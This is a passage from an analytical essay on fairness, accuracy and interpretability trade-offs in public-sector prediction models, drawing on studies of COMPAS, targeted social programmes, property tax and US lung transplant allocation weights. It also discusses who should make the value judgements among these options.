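*Designing Interfaces to Help Stakeholders Comprehend, Navigate, and Manage Algorithmic Trade-Offs* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) presents a display that lets people explore a whole front, which a table of five rows can't show. It uses the COMPAS data on reoffending. A slider sets the cut-off, which trades wrongly flagged defendants against missed reoffenders. Users can also pick a point on a curve of total errors against disparity, the gap between two groups in the number of errors of each kind. At one cut-off, reducing the racial disparity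 from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651.

The researchers tested the display on 286 people recruited online. One group saw the results as coloured dots, another read the same facts as text, and a third answered the questions with no display.

| | No display | Dots | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 93 | 86 |
| Correct answers about basic concepts | 63.2% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
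| Correct answers about trade-offs | 36.7% | 55.8% | 65.6% |

Both displays helped people understand the trade-offs, and plain text did at least as well as the picture. Even with text, about a third of the answers about trade-offs were wrong or "I don't know", though with only two such questions the test was rough. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the three groups, so an agency would have to set a short test, rather than ask stakeholders, to find out whether they have understood a display.

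Of the people who used a display, 22.3% came to trust the algorithm more and 25.1% came to trust it less. One participant was put off by how easily the settings could produce almost any result. That reaction is reasonable, and hiding the settings to win trust would make the display worse.

This display counted errors instead of showing rates, because counts are easier to explain, and it offered only one definition of unfairness. Of six experts the researchers interviewed, one wanted five more comparisons, while another warned that added complexity would make the tool less intuitive. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), the published account of the study, assumes that designers and developers have already turned their goals into measures. Stakeholders who join at the display stage can choose a point on the curve but have had no say in what the axes measure.

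Robertson and colleagues address the choice of fairness measure with ManyFairHPO, a tool that searches for models that do well on accuracy and several fairness measures at once. It shows how badly models optimized for one kind of fairness do on another, so that people can set priorities after seeing these conflicts. In a hypothetical law school example, the university and its equality committee first agree to weight accuracy and equal admission rates at 0.5 each. The tool then shows that one model with more equal admission rates accepts 13% of Black applicants, while a model that aims to treat similar applicants alike accepts 8%. However, the first model also accepts more who are unqualified. Worried that these students might struggle and reinforce prejudice, the two sides change the weights to 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for equal admission rates and 0.3 for treating similar applicants alike.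 The display helps them notice the conflict, but a weighted sum still picks the final model, so it can miss a compromise such as B even if the display showed it.

Two models can be equally accurate and fair but rely on different facts. One might rank families by past evictions and another by neighbourhood. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2025) groups models by how heavily they rely on each feature. Users first set how close two models' accuracy and fairness must be to count as similar, and how far apart to count as different. The software then learns which differences in feature use go with differences in results, and uses this to form the groups. Stakeholders can choose a group whose use of features fits what they know about the problem. But the groups depend on the limits users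 set (0.05 and 0.2 in the paper), and two models in the same group may still select different people.

### How a menu can steer the choice

Chor and colleagues want developers to draw "a menu of several different options" from the Pareto front, but do not say how to pick them. That selection could decide which model is chosen. If people tend to choose compromises, as shoppers do, a menu of A, B and C favours B. Replacing C with model G, which finds 63 families at a recall ratio of 0.10, makes A the compromise. The developers could defend including G because it is Pareto-optimal.

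The experiment by Yu and colleagues can't show how strong this effect is for prediction models, because it varied the form of the display and not the number or order of the options. On the slider, 29.4% of participants chose the middle model, but it also made the fewest errors in total, so they may have chosen it for either reason.

The starting point may also matter. Rodolfa and colleagues started with the 150 people at highest risk and described one measure of the alternatives as an "additional cost of equity". They could have started with the equal-recall list and said that the office could find three more people by accepting unequal recall. The numbers would be the same, but stakeholders might think a different option needs justifying.

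Developers can reduce their influence on the choice by stating how they will shorten the list of models before they see the results, and by showing the full Pareto front alongside the shortlist. They can also vary the shortlist between stakeholders, by changing the order of the models or the model at the end of the range. If the preferred model changes with the shortlist, the preference is too weak to justify a choice.

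## How much accuracy do fairness and interpretability cost in practice?

If the invented agency has 100 places, it finds seven fewer families with the fairest model than with the most accurate one. On real records, researchers have measured accuracy losses from zero to about 16 percentage points. Much of this variation depends on how many places a programme has, which kind of equality it aims for, and whether it can use separate cut-offs for different groups.

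### Four programmes where fairness cost almost nothing

The best evidence that the loss of accuracy is small comes from Rodolfa and colleagues, who studied four programmes that can serve only a small share of cases. They had worked with public agencies on three of them. For the fourth, they used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, and imagined a service that helps projects at risk of missing their funding goal.

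| Programme | Outcome predicted | Places | Cases with the outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | jail booking within 12 months | 500 | 12% | white and non-white residents |
| Housing inspection, San Jose, California | safety violation within a year | 500 | 43% | richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | student does not return next year | 10,000 | 25% | students well above the usual age for their grade, and others |
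| School crowdfunding, United States | project not fully funded within four months | 1,000 | 24% | schools with more and less poverty |

They trained a grid of models on one cohort and used the next cohort to pick a model and divide the places so that recall was equal between groups. They then retrained the model and applied the same division to a third, later cohort. They repeated this for 5 to 10 test cohorts, depending on the programme.

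Before the adjustment, recall in Johnson County was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the gap in El Salvador reached 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these gaps, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme. One point is five people on a list of 500, or 100 students on a list of 10,000. In one test in Johnson County, the researchers adjusted every model in the grid, and precision fell by an average of 0.06 points.

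None of the differences in precision was statistically significant. But with so few test cohorts, a significance test could easily miss a real loss of a point or so. In Los Angeles, a similar adjustment lowered precision by two points.

The result held for every list size the researchers tried in Johnson County. They also tried a more elaborate method that picks the best model for each group separately, but it was less reliable for Hispanic residents, who made up about 11% of the population. A model can look unusually precise on such a small group by chance. The method then gives the group too few places because it overestimates how many people in need those places will reach. When the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic residents made up more than 20%, the method was as reliable as the simpler one.

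These results come from programmes that help people or prioritise inspections. The programmes have few places, measure fairness by recall and can set a different cut-off for each group. An agency that investigates parents, serves half of all applicants or cannot use race in its decisions should not expect the same results.

### When an agency can only choose between models

An agency that cannot use separate cut-offs has to find a fairer model among those its developers can train. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, quote a law review article by Emily Black and colleagues, which reports that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. Researchers call this model multiplicity. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform about as well as the best one. With 100 places to fill, two models may each find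 60 families but not the same 60, so one model could be fairer or simpler than the other and just as accurate.

But the developers may not have trained such a model. In Johnson County, every unadjusted model in the grid had a significant gap in recall, so the agency could not have eliminated the gap by picking the fairest one. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* also reports that choosing fairer models from a grid generally lowered precision at top k considerably.

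A likely reason is that the models in a grid are all trained for accuracy on the same records. If those records describe one group's needs poorly, thousands of models can share that weakness. Multiplicity is more useful when developers search for fair models, for example by changing the features or the training objective.

At the invented agency, most of the accuracy lost by choosing B over A comes from the ban on separate cut-offs. Separate cut-offs would have given almost the same recall ratio with a loss of one family instead of four.

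### Corrections that cost more, or fail

Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*, tested 26 fairness methods and combinations of methods on reoffending records for 5,278 Black and white defendants in Florida (the COMPAS data) and 2,885 people released from prisons in Catalonia. The table shows some of their results. Accuracy here means the overall percentage of correct predictions, and gaps between groups are in percentage points.

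| Method | Florida: accuracy | Florida: false positive gap | Florida: recall gap | Catalonia: accuracy | Catalonia: false positive gap | Catalonia: recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68% | 18.0 | 2.5 | 72% | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Change the features | 67% | 21.1 | 28.1 | 71% | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Equalise error rates | 64% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 70% | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Three-stage combination | 68% | 3.2 | 0.6 | 66% | 2.6 | 0.02 |

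In Florida, changing the features to remove differences between groups made the model worse on every measure shown here. The recall gap grew from 2.5 points to 28.1, and accuracy fell by a point. Equalising error rates nearly removed the false positive gap but lowered accuracy by four points.

The three-stage combination changes the features, trains the model against a second model that predicts the person's group, and then revises borderline predictions. It reduced accuracy by six points in Catalonia but did not reduce it in Florida. An agency therefore can't assume that a method will reduce accuracy as little on its own records as it did elsewhere.

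Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With test sets of roughly 1,600 people in Florida and 900 in Catalonia, accuracy can easily shift by a percentage point or more, and the best of 26 methods may have ranked first by luck.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a correction that uses group-specific thresholds in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, health care and farm lending. It reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where selection rates differed between groups by more than 20 percentage points before the correction. It increased the disparity in 3 of the 4 where they differed by less than 5 points. When the gap is that small, a correction may mostly respond to chance differences in the training data.

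Each of the five failures with large gaps became an improvement under one of two checks, either requiring a minimum group size or setting the cut-offs on data not used for training. Rodolfa and colleagues had set their cut-offs on a separate cohort from the start, which may help explain why their adjustments worked more reliably.

Narla also found that corrections that cut disparity by 96–97% lowered accuracy by between 1 and 16 percentage points, depending on the model. The corrections may not have caused all of this loss. Narla set the cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy (the average of the percentage correct among people with the outcome and the percentage correct among people without it) but measured the loss in ordinary accuracy. If an outcome is rare, maximising balanced accuracy usually means flagging many more people, which can lower ordinary accuracy even without a fairness correction.

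In 2017, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that satisfying common definitions of fairness in criminal justice means giving up some public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that such estimates count errors against rearrest records, which reflect whom the police arrest as well as who offends. If the records are biased, a correction for fairness that seems to reduce accuracy may not make predictions of actual offending any worse. This objection applies less to outcomes that are easier to observe, such as whether a school project reached its funding goal.

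### When accuracy and fairness improve together

An agency has to give up accuracy for fairness only when it chooses among models on the Pareto front, where no model is better on one without being worse on the other. If its current method is far from the front, it can improve both. The invented agency would do this by replacing its waiting list with any of the candidate models.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in American property taxes. Counties tax homes on their estimated market value. Assessors often have little information about each home, so their estimates tend towards the local average. The estimates therefore overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. Better information can correct both the inaccuracy and the unfairness.

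Using 26 million home sales, the researchers compared a model that used three facts about each home with one that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of these. In another test, the researchers added census data about the neighbourhood to existing assessments. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and in the other nine, one improved while the other worsened.

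Fairness in this study meant taxing cheap and expensive homes in proportion to their value, so a perfectly accurate assessment would also be perfectly fair, which is not true under every fairness measure. The study also tested improvements on simple models and existing assessments, and the researchers warn that trade-offs may be more common for agencies that already use the best available methods.

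Even in property tax, more accurate assessments can be less fair, depending on which errors are corrected. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal corrects an overvaluation, but if most successful appeals are for expensive homes, the tax burden shifts further towards cheap ones.

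### Why the cost varies

The cost of separate cut-offs depends on how many places the agency has to move and who gains and loses them. Suppose it moves m places from the comparison group to the disadvantaged group. Let q₁ be the share of the families losing a place who are in need, and q₂ the share of the families gaining one who are in need. The number of correctly chosen families then falls by

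m × (q₁ − q₂).

Suppose model A selects 40 of the 240 families in need in the comparison group and 22 of the 220 in the disadvantaged group. If 50% of the families who lose places are in need, and 40% of those who gain them are, the agency can equalise recall by moving about 17 places to the disadvantaged group. It would then select about 1.7 fewer families in need overall, which is 17 × (0.5 − 0.4).

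Now suppose the records are much less informative about the disadvantaged group, so that only 10% of the families gaining places are in need. Each move does less to raise that group's recall, so the agency has to move about 26 places. At 0.4 correct choices lost per move, it loses about 10.4 in total. The initial gap is the same in both cases, but the agency loses about six times as many correct choices closing it when the model predicts one group's needs poorly.

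Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity helped keep the loss of accuracy small in their programmes. When there are few places, the cut-off lies among the highest scores, where many people in every group are likely to need help. The agency then has to move only a few places between groups to make selection fairer, and most of the people who gain them need the help. The researchers expect larger losses in programmes that reach further down the list, although they found no such increase across the list sizes they tested.

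Scarcity can also make the original disparity worse. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) show that when an agency serves people strictly in order of priority, the ratio between two groups' chances of being served can become extremely large as places become scarcer. In their example, a city houses homeless families before single adults. If the city has 468 places, which is enough for 5% of the shelter population, it houses 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people. The difference is only about one percentage point, but it makes refugees 26% more likely to get housing.

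If the city instead reserves 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults, the difference in chances falls to 13%. Moon and Guha do not measure how this affects accuracy. About 140 of the 468 places now go to single adults, whom the city had ranked below families. If the ranking reflects real differences in need, a substantial share of places now goes to people who need them less.

The loss of accuracy also depends on which kind of equality is required, especially when groups have different rates of need. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with 500 in need in group 1 and 200 in group 2, and a model predicts need perfectly. If the agency has 100 places, it can select 50 people in need from each group, so equal selection rates don't reduce accuracy.

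With 700 places, the model could select everyone in need. But if the agency requires equal selection rates, it has to select 350 people from each group. It then misses 150 people in need in group 1 and gives 150 places in group 2 to people without the need, so precision falls from 100% to 79%. Requiring equal recall would not lower precision, because the agency could reach everyone in need in both groups. A figure for the accuracy lost to fairness therefore means little without the fairness measure and the number of places.

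### How much accuracy do simpler models lose?

Researchers also disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Hunsicker and colleagues (2025) say the most accurate methods are often the least transparent, though they accept that this depends on the context.

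Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared the two kinds of model on public policy problems. One task was to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing so that they could get tutoring. The other was to identify homes in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. In each case, the agency could act on 25% of the students or homes on its list.

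| Task and measure | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students: overall accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students: precision in the top 25% | 77% | 77% |
| Homes: overall accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Homes: precision in the top 25% | 85% | 78% |

The models had almost the same overall accuracy on both tasks, but for the homes that assessors would inspect, the best opaque model's precision was seven points higher, or seven more correct choices in every 100. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this difference. Only one opaque model had this advantage. The other two had a precision of 77% and 78%, no better than a decision tree.

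Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the models. They recruited 168 people working in education for the student task and 168 working in real estate for the housing task. Participants had to predict a model's output for a given student or home and identify the feature that mattered most to the model. On average, they did no better with interpretable models than with opaque ones, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree diagram assumed the top feature was the most important, even though the instructions showed otherwise.

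These survey results don't show that opaque models are as easy to check as simple ones. Participants spent about ten minutes on the survey, had no real case to decide, and saw a summary of which features mattered most. They did not have to find a wrong entry in a record or explain a decision to a parent. The opaque model in the survey was a random forest, so we also can't infer from the results whether people would understand the more precise model that performed best on the housing task.

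*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison on administrative data, in which models predicted which Danish students would complete their degrees. It measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen student who completes the degree gets a higher score than one who does not. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

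| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Grade average and study programme | up to 64.6% |
| LSTM, an older neural network for sequences | 67.4% |
| Logistic regression | 68.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | 68.5% |
| Transformer, a more recent neural network | 69.6% |

Replacing the grade average with logistic regression produced most of the improvement, about four points. The transformer added only 1.1 more. Fairness was broadly similar across the methods, except that the LSTM predicted more evenly across groups. Choosing the LSTM over the transformer for that reason would lose 2.2 points, twice as much as choosing logistic regression for its simplicity.

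The gain from logistic regression could matter in practice, because Denmark had decided to cut university admissions by 10%. Nielsen and colleagues looked at students admitted on their grades and compared the tenth whom each model ranked lowest with those who had the lowest grade averages. Completion rates were at least 9.8 percentage points lower in the models' bottom tenth, so even the simplest model was better than grade averages at identifying students who would drop out.

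But applicants can understand a grade average more easily than a regression on their whole transcript, so the largest gain in accuracy in the Danish study may also bring the largest loss of transparency. Similar concerns affect whether property assessors adopt prediction models. According to a 2019 survey that Smith and colleagues cite, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models, and one in four respondents said the difficulty of explaining predictions to taxpayers was an obstacle.

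Studies of this kind often treat logistic regression as the interpretable option, but a caseworker may not find it interpretable. In Allegheny County, it performed as well as the best random forest but used too many features for anyone to work out a score on paper. That result does not show how much accuracy a ten-item scorecard would lose, so an agency that wants one has to build and test it.

### What remains to be weighed

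If separate cut-offs are lawful and reduce precision by less than a point, people with very different priorities can often accept the same model. In Johnson County, only someone who cared more about roughly five correct choices in 500 than about a 50% gap in recall would reject the adjustment. The agency can adopt it without agreeing on exactly how to weight fairness against accuracy, but it still has to tell stakeholders which people would lose a place.

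The same applies to interpretability. Logistic regression was as precise as the best opaque model for the Portuguese students, so a school that prefers a simpler model would lose no precision. For the King County homes, assessors would have to decide whether interpretability was worth losing seven correct choices per 100 inspections.

An agency can measure how much accuracy it would lose by testing fairness corrections and simple models on its own later records. If the loss is negligible, it may not need to decide how to weigh accuracy against fairness and interpretability. Stakeholders' time is better spent on cases where the loss is large, the law rules out the correction that loses the least accuracy, or improving one kind of fairness makes another worse.

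## When should stakeholders' value judgements decide, and when should they not?

If a fairer or simpler model finds fewer people in need, somebody has to decide whether the loss is acceptable. Chor and colleagues give that decision to stakeholders. They do not set out a full argument for this, but four premises would support it:

1. Once people agree on the criteria, the agency can drop every dominated model.
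2. Choosing among the remaining models means giving up some of one good to get more of another.
3. Measurements show how much of each good a model delivers, but not how much of one is worth losing for the other.
4. Accountable officials and the people affected have a standing to judge this that modellers lack.

### Which models can an agency drop?

The first premise follows from the definition of a dominated model, so any dispute will be about the criteria. For example, if model E, which B dominates, reached many more families in remote villages, those villages' representatives would want it back on the list.

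People must also agree on which direction is better on a fairness measure. If two equally accurate models have recall ratios of 1.00 and 1.14, an agency that wants equal recall would drop the second, but one with Allegheny County's goal would drop the first.

The second premise is true of the models being considered, but the agency might avoid the sacrifice by paying for more places, as with the expanded lists in Los Angeles. If half of the families just below B's cut-off need support, eight more places would let B find as many families as A does now, while keeping B's recall ratio. The budget holder would have to decide whether that is worth the price of eight places, which is a more ordinary decision than how many families to miss in exchange for a fairer list.

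### Can research settle what a gain is worth?

Some apparent conflicts between values are disagreements about facts. If caseworkers want the scorecard D only because they expect to catch more mistakes with it, the agency can run a field trial and count the mistakes they catch. It can then compare D with the other models on correct choices alone. But a trial can't settle the matter for a parent who thinks that families are owed a reason for a decision even if giving one doesn't improve accuracy.

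An agency could also survey people about how many families they would give up for a better recall ratio. The average answer would show how much respondents value the gain. The third premise still holds, because the agency would have to decide whose answers count and whether to follow them.

### Why stakeholders rather than modellers?

Officials and affected people have different grounds for a say. Officials control the budget and answer to courts, legislators and voters for what the agency does. The people the model scores live with its mistakes and may know about harms that the records don't show. Chor and colleagues give an example from their foster care programme, where they measure fairness by recall on the assumption that extra help does no harm. But foster carers may experience that help as extra scrutiny, or even stigma. If they do, the agency may need to compare groups by wrong flags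 as well as recall.

People who are entitled to decide can still judge badly. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, describes the "God committee" in Seattle, which decided in the 1960s who would receive dialysis. Its members relied heavily on their ideas of a patient's social worth, especially economic status, and favoured people they thought respectable. An agency can reduce the risk of such favouritism by ruling out some reasons in advance and by asking people to choose between models without knowing which individuals would gain.

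The fourth premise also leaves open what should happen when officials and affected people disagree. Officials usually have the legal power to decide, so affected people may have only a right to be heard.

Modellers often understand the options better than anyone else involved, which makes them good advisers. They can point out that a stakeholder's preferences conflict, or that a preferred model performs badly for a small group. But nobody appointed them to decide how to weigh one family's interests against another's, and the public cannot remove them if they decide badly.

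### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas on values in science

The argument so far assumes that modellers can measure the options and leave the value judgements to others. Philosophers of science have debated a similar division of labour since the 1950s.

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Richard Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists have to make value judgements when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

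Developers face this problem when they shorten the list of models. B found one more family than D on average over six test periods, with a standard error of about 0.8. If the developers wrongly conclude that B is better on accuracy and fairness and delete D, stakeholders lose the only model that staff can read. If they wrongly keep D, the table has one unnecessary row. The first mistake is much worse, so developers should require strong evidence before deleting D.

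Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. On this view, the developers should keep D on the list and report a probability of about 87% that B finds more families on average. This figure treats the six periods as independent and assumes no prior view about which model is better. A director who cares only about correct choices might then choose B, while a caseworker might accept probably finding one fewer family in exchange for a readable model.

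In Chor and colleagues' final step, developers present measurements and stakeholders weigh them, which is close to Jeffrey's view. But Rudner had anticipated that view. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has also accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

Heather Douglas developed a broader objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Classifying the doubtful slides as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while classifying them as healthy could leave people exposed to a poison. The scientists had to classify the slides before anyone could calculate a probability, so a regulator who saw only the final figure could not undo their choices.

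Developers make many value judgements, such as whether one night in a shelter after a house fire counts as homelessness. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) argues that technical definitions of fairness also contain implicit value judgements, and connects those definitions to philosophical theories to make the judgements explicit.

The choice of label can determine which principle of justice a programme follows. Drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster, Das describes three principles that institutions use to share out scarce goods. Suppose an agency can support one of three families and can score each family's well-being from 0 to 100.

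| Family | Without support | With support | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Y | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Z | 70 | 90 | 20 |

An agency that serves those in greatest need picks X, as most American homelessness services would. One that wants the best final result picks Z, as some selective schools do with their applicants, and one that wants the largest improvement picks Y, as in battlefield triage. A model that predicts who will become homeless without help ranks families by need. If the developers chose that label without consulting stakeholders, they also chose the principle, and stakeholders who compare A, B and C will never see an option based on a different principle.

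In later work, Douglas argued that scientists may use values to decide how much evidence to require, but not as a substitute for evidence. Developers may therefore keep D because deleting it wrongly would be a serious mistake. They may not delete it because they dislike scorecards, or raise its measured accuracy because they like them.

No panel could review every technical choice, but developers can find out which ones matter. They can rebuild the list of candidate models under each reasonable alternative, such as a stricter definition of homelessness, and see whether the list changes. If it does, stakeholders should hear about the choice before they compare models; otherwise, developers only need to record it. Chor and colleagues partly provide for this, because they want stakeholders involved from when the agency defines the problem.

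### The case for explicit weights

Defenders of weights can accept all four premises and still object to leaving each choice to a discussion. They agree that people must judge what matters, but they think people should state that judgement as a number and apply it to every choice.

Their first argument is that every choice implies something about the exchange rate, even if nobody states it. An agency that picks B over A gives up four families for a gain of 0.20 in the recall ratio, or one family for each 0.05. Suppose a second panel at the same agency, working on another programme, refuses to give up one family for a gain of 0.10. Fairness then counts for less in the second programme, perhaps only because different people made the choice, and a published weight would expose the difference.

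There may be good reasons for the two programmes to differ. Das stresses that a principle that is right for one institution need not be right for another. But the agency should be able to give those reasons, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the difference. A single choice also sets only a lower limit on the weight. Picking B over A shows that the agency values the gain at four families or more, but not how many more.

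The second argument is that outsiders can check published weights. A parent, a journalist or a court can recalculate the scores and find out whether the agency followed its own rule. They can't do this if the agency says only that "the panel considered all the factors". Weights also make it harder for an official to choose a model for a private reason and give a respectable explanation afterwards.

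The third argument is that a formula is more practical than consulting stakeholders. In Chor and colleagues' worked example, the agency may retrain its models every month, and each retraining can produce hundreds of candidates with slightly different results. A formula can pick one in seconds, but no agency can assemble caseworkers, officials and families 12 times a year to compare the candidates.

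The agency therefore needs an explicit rule, but the rule does not have to be a weighted sum. Stakeholders could instead tell staff to use the most accurate model whose recall ratio is not clearly below 0.80, and to prefer a readable scorecard if it finds at most two fewer families. Staff could apply this rule every month, and outsiders could check it. The stakeholders would also decide when staff should return the choice to them, for example if the rule selects a model that finds five fewer families than the most accurate one.

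*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* infers weights from people's choices instead of asking them to state the weights. The researchers spoke to officials at the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which had more than 66,000 homeless people in its area on any night and about 22,800 homes to allocate in a year. They concluded that choosing between two policies is feasible, whereas "articulating a full preference profile is very challenging". They therefore propose asking people to choose between two whole policies a moderate number of times, typically about ten in surveys of this kind. Software keeps all the sets of weights that fit the answers, with some allowance for inconsistency. One version then recommends the policy with the best worst-case result across those sets. This reflects uncertainty about the weights better than treating one set as exact, but a method that assumes fixed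 weights still can't represent a stakeholder whose exchange rate between criteria changes.

### Lung transplants in the United States

Lung transplants are a useful test of these arguments because the United States has ranked patients by published weights since March 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. Each candidate's score for a donated lung is a weighted sum of attributes, including medical urgency, expected survival after a transplant and distance from the donor. Although the score ranks patients rather than models, choosing the weights is much like choosing a model, because each set of weights produces different rankings, deaths and travel distances.

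The older rules set exchange rates between attributes without stating them. Officials who analysed the rules found that closeness to the donor in effect made up 81% of the score (Farr, 2022). The lung committee, a group of mostly volunteer clinicians and patient representatives, then tried to find out what the weights should be. Its members and people from the wider transplant community used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, comparing attributes in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. OPTN (2020) translated the answers into exchange rates. The table shows what one fewer day of expected survival on the waiting list was worth.

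| Source of the weights | Nautical miles closer to the donor | Extra days of survival after a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Older rules | 1.2 | 2 |
| Committee | 47 | 2.8 |
| Community | 27.2 | 0.9 |

Both groups gave distance far less importance than the older rules did, which supports the claim that unstated exchange rates can differ greatly from what people want. But stated weights can also be unreliable. One committee member found the distance rates unsettling and would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. Committee members had considered survival for one year after a transplant, while many community participants commented on longer-term survival, so the two groups were partly answering different questions. The community exercise had fewer than 200 respondents, and some patients felt that they were playing God.

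The committee did not simply adopt these answers. In *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023) reversed the usual procedure of picking weights and then simulating the results. Users of their software first set targets, such as the fewest possible deaths with a median journey of at most 200 nautical miles and no fall in the transplant rate for young children. The software then found weights to meet them. In that example, simulated deaths fell from 1,077 to 932. The researchers argue that people find it easier to debate outcomes than weights.

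They also plotted deaths on the waiting list against distance. Some new scores would prevent more than 100 deaths a year without longer journeys, so nobody had to weigh deaths against miles to reject the older rules. Among the new scores, the committee chose a weight of 10% on placement efficiency, which rewards short distances. The curve bent at about that weight. Lower weights lengthened journeys but saved few additional lives, and higher weights shortened journeys but caused many more deaths.

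The committee still had to make that choice after seeing the bend, because someone who cared enough about cost and delay could have accepted more deaths for shorter journeys. It made a value judgement after seeing measured trade-offs, as Chor and colleagues recommend, and published the result as weights, as their critics would want. One weakness was that the simulation used records from 2009 to 2011. Early results after the change were encouraging. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reports higher transplant rates, although Hartwig chairs the lung committee.

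### The dispute over the new lung weights

In October 2025, HRSA reported that organ procurement organisations were more often skipping patients at the top of the list, and that the increase coincided with the new lung score. The OPTN Board asked the lung committee for changes. One option was to raise the weight on placement efficiency to 15% and give fewer points for long distances, so that staff would have fewer distant hospitals to contact.

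OPTN (2025) recorded the committee's discussion on 17 November. In simulations, this option shortened journeys by about 100 nautical miles, while deaths on the waiting list rose slightly but within the margin of error. Very short patients, many of them women, already had lower transplant rates, which might fall slightly further. Several members wanted another three to six months of data, because skipping had recently become less common without any change to the score. Twelve members recommended no change for now. When members were asked which option they would pick if they had to, nine chose the 15% weight and three abstained.

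Three days later, the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15% as an emergency measure (OPTN, 2025). The figures in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* show that the Board took the extra five percentage points proportionally from all the other weights.

| Attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
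| Blood type, immune sensitivity and height | 15% | 14.2% |
| Children and past living donors | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

Because the weights are public, anyone can work out what the Board changed. Before the change, the full range of placement efficiency counted 0.40 times as much as the full range of waiting-list survival (10 ÷ 25). Afterwards it counted 0.64 times as much (15 ÷ 23.6), an increase of 59%. The other attributes kept the same weights relative to one another. A patient who objects can point to the exact number that changed, which would be much harder if a panel had switched from one opaque model to another.

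Publishing the weights did not give patients or experts control over them. In *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), the Lung Transplant Foundation objects that the Board acted without prior public comment and against the committee's unanimous advice. LifeLink of Georgia, which arranges organ donations, accepted the Board's right to decide in its public comment but asked the Board to explain why it had departed from the committee's recommendation.

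The Board had reasons to act quickly. An HRSA representative told the committee that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list and that allocation should be orderly, not arbitrary. The Board could also reverse the change if it did harm, and HRSA expected useful data within about two months. But a representative of the registry that runs the simulations warned that deaths on the waiting list are too rare for a real change to show up quickly, and that a higher efficiency weight might make skipping worse.

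The two sides therefore disagreed about facts as well as values. Nobody had shown that the new weight would reduce skipping, and the committee had no data on whether a skipped patient was more likely to die. More monitoring could have answered some of these questions. But waiting could have prolonged any harm from skipping, so the Board had to decide how much evidence to require before acting, the kind of judgement Rudner described.

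Hospitals now use the new weights, according to OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*, but OPTN still presents them as a proposal going through its formal policy process. Public comment closed on 3 July 2026. The weights took effect as an emergency measure, which expires after 12 months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it.

### When a value judgement should decide

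The four premises support a value judgement only when nothing else can settle the choice. An agency can check five conditions, preferably in the order shown, because each check relies on the ones before it.

| Condition | Example of failure | What should settle the choice instead |
|---|---|---|
| The measures capture what the agency cares about | the label counts a foster child's move to a better home as a failure | a better outcome measure |
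| Every model meets the legal minimums | a model uses information that the law forbids | the law |
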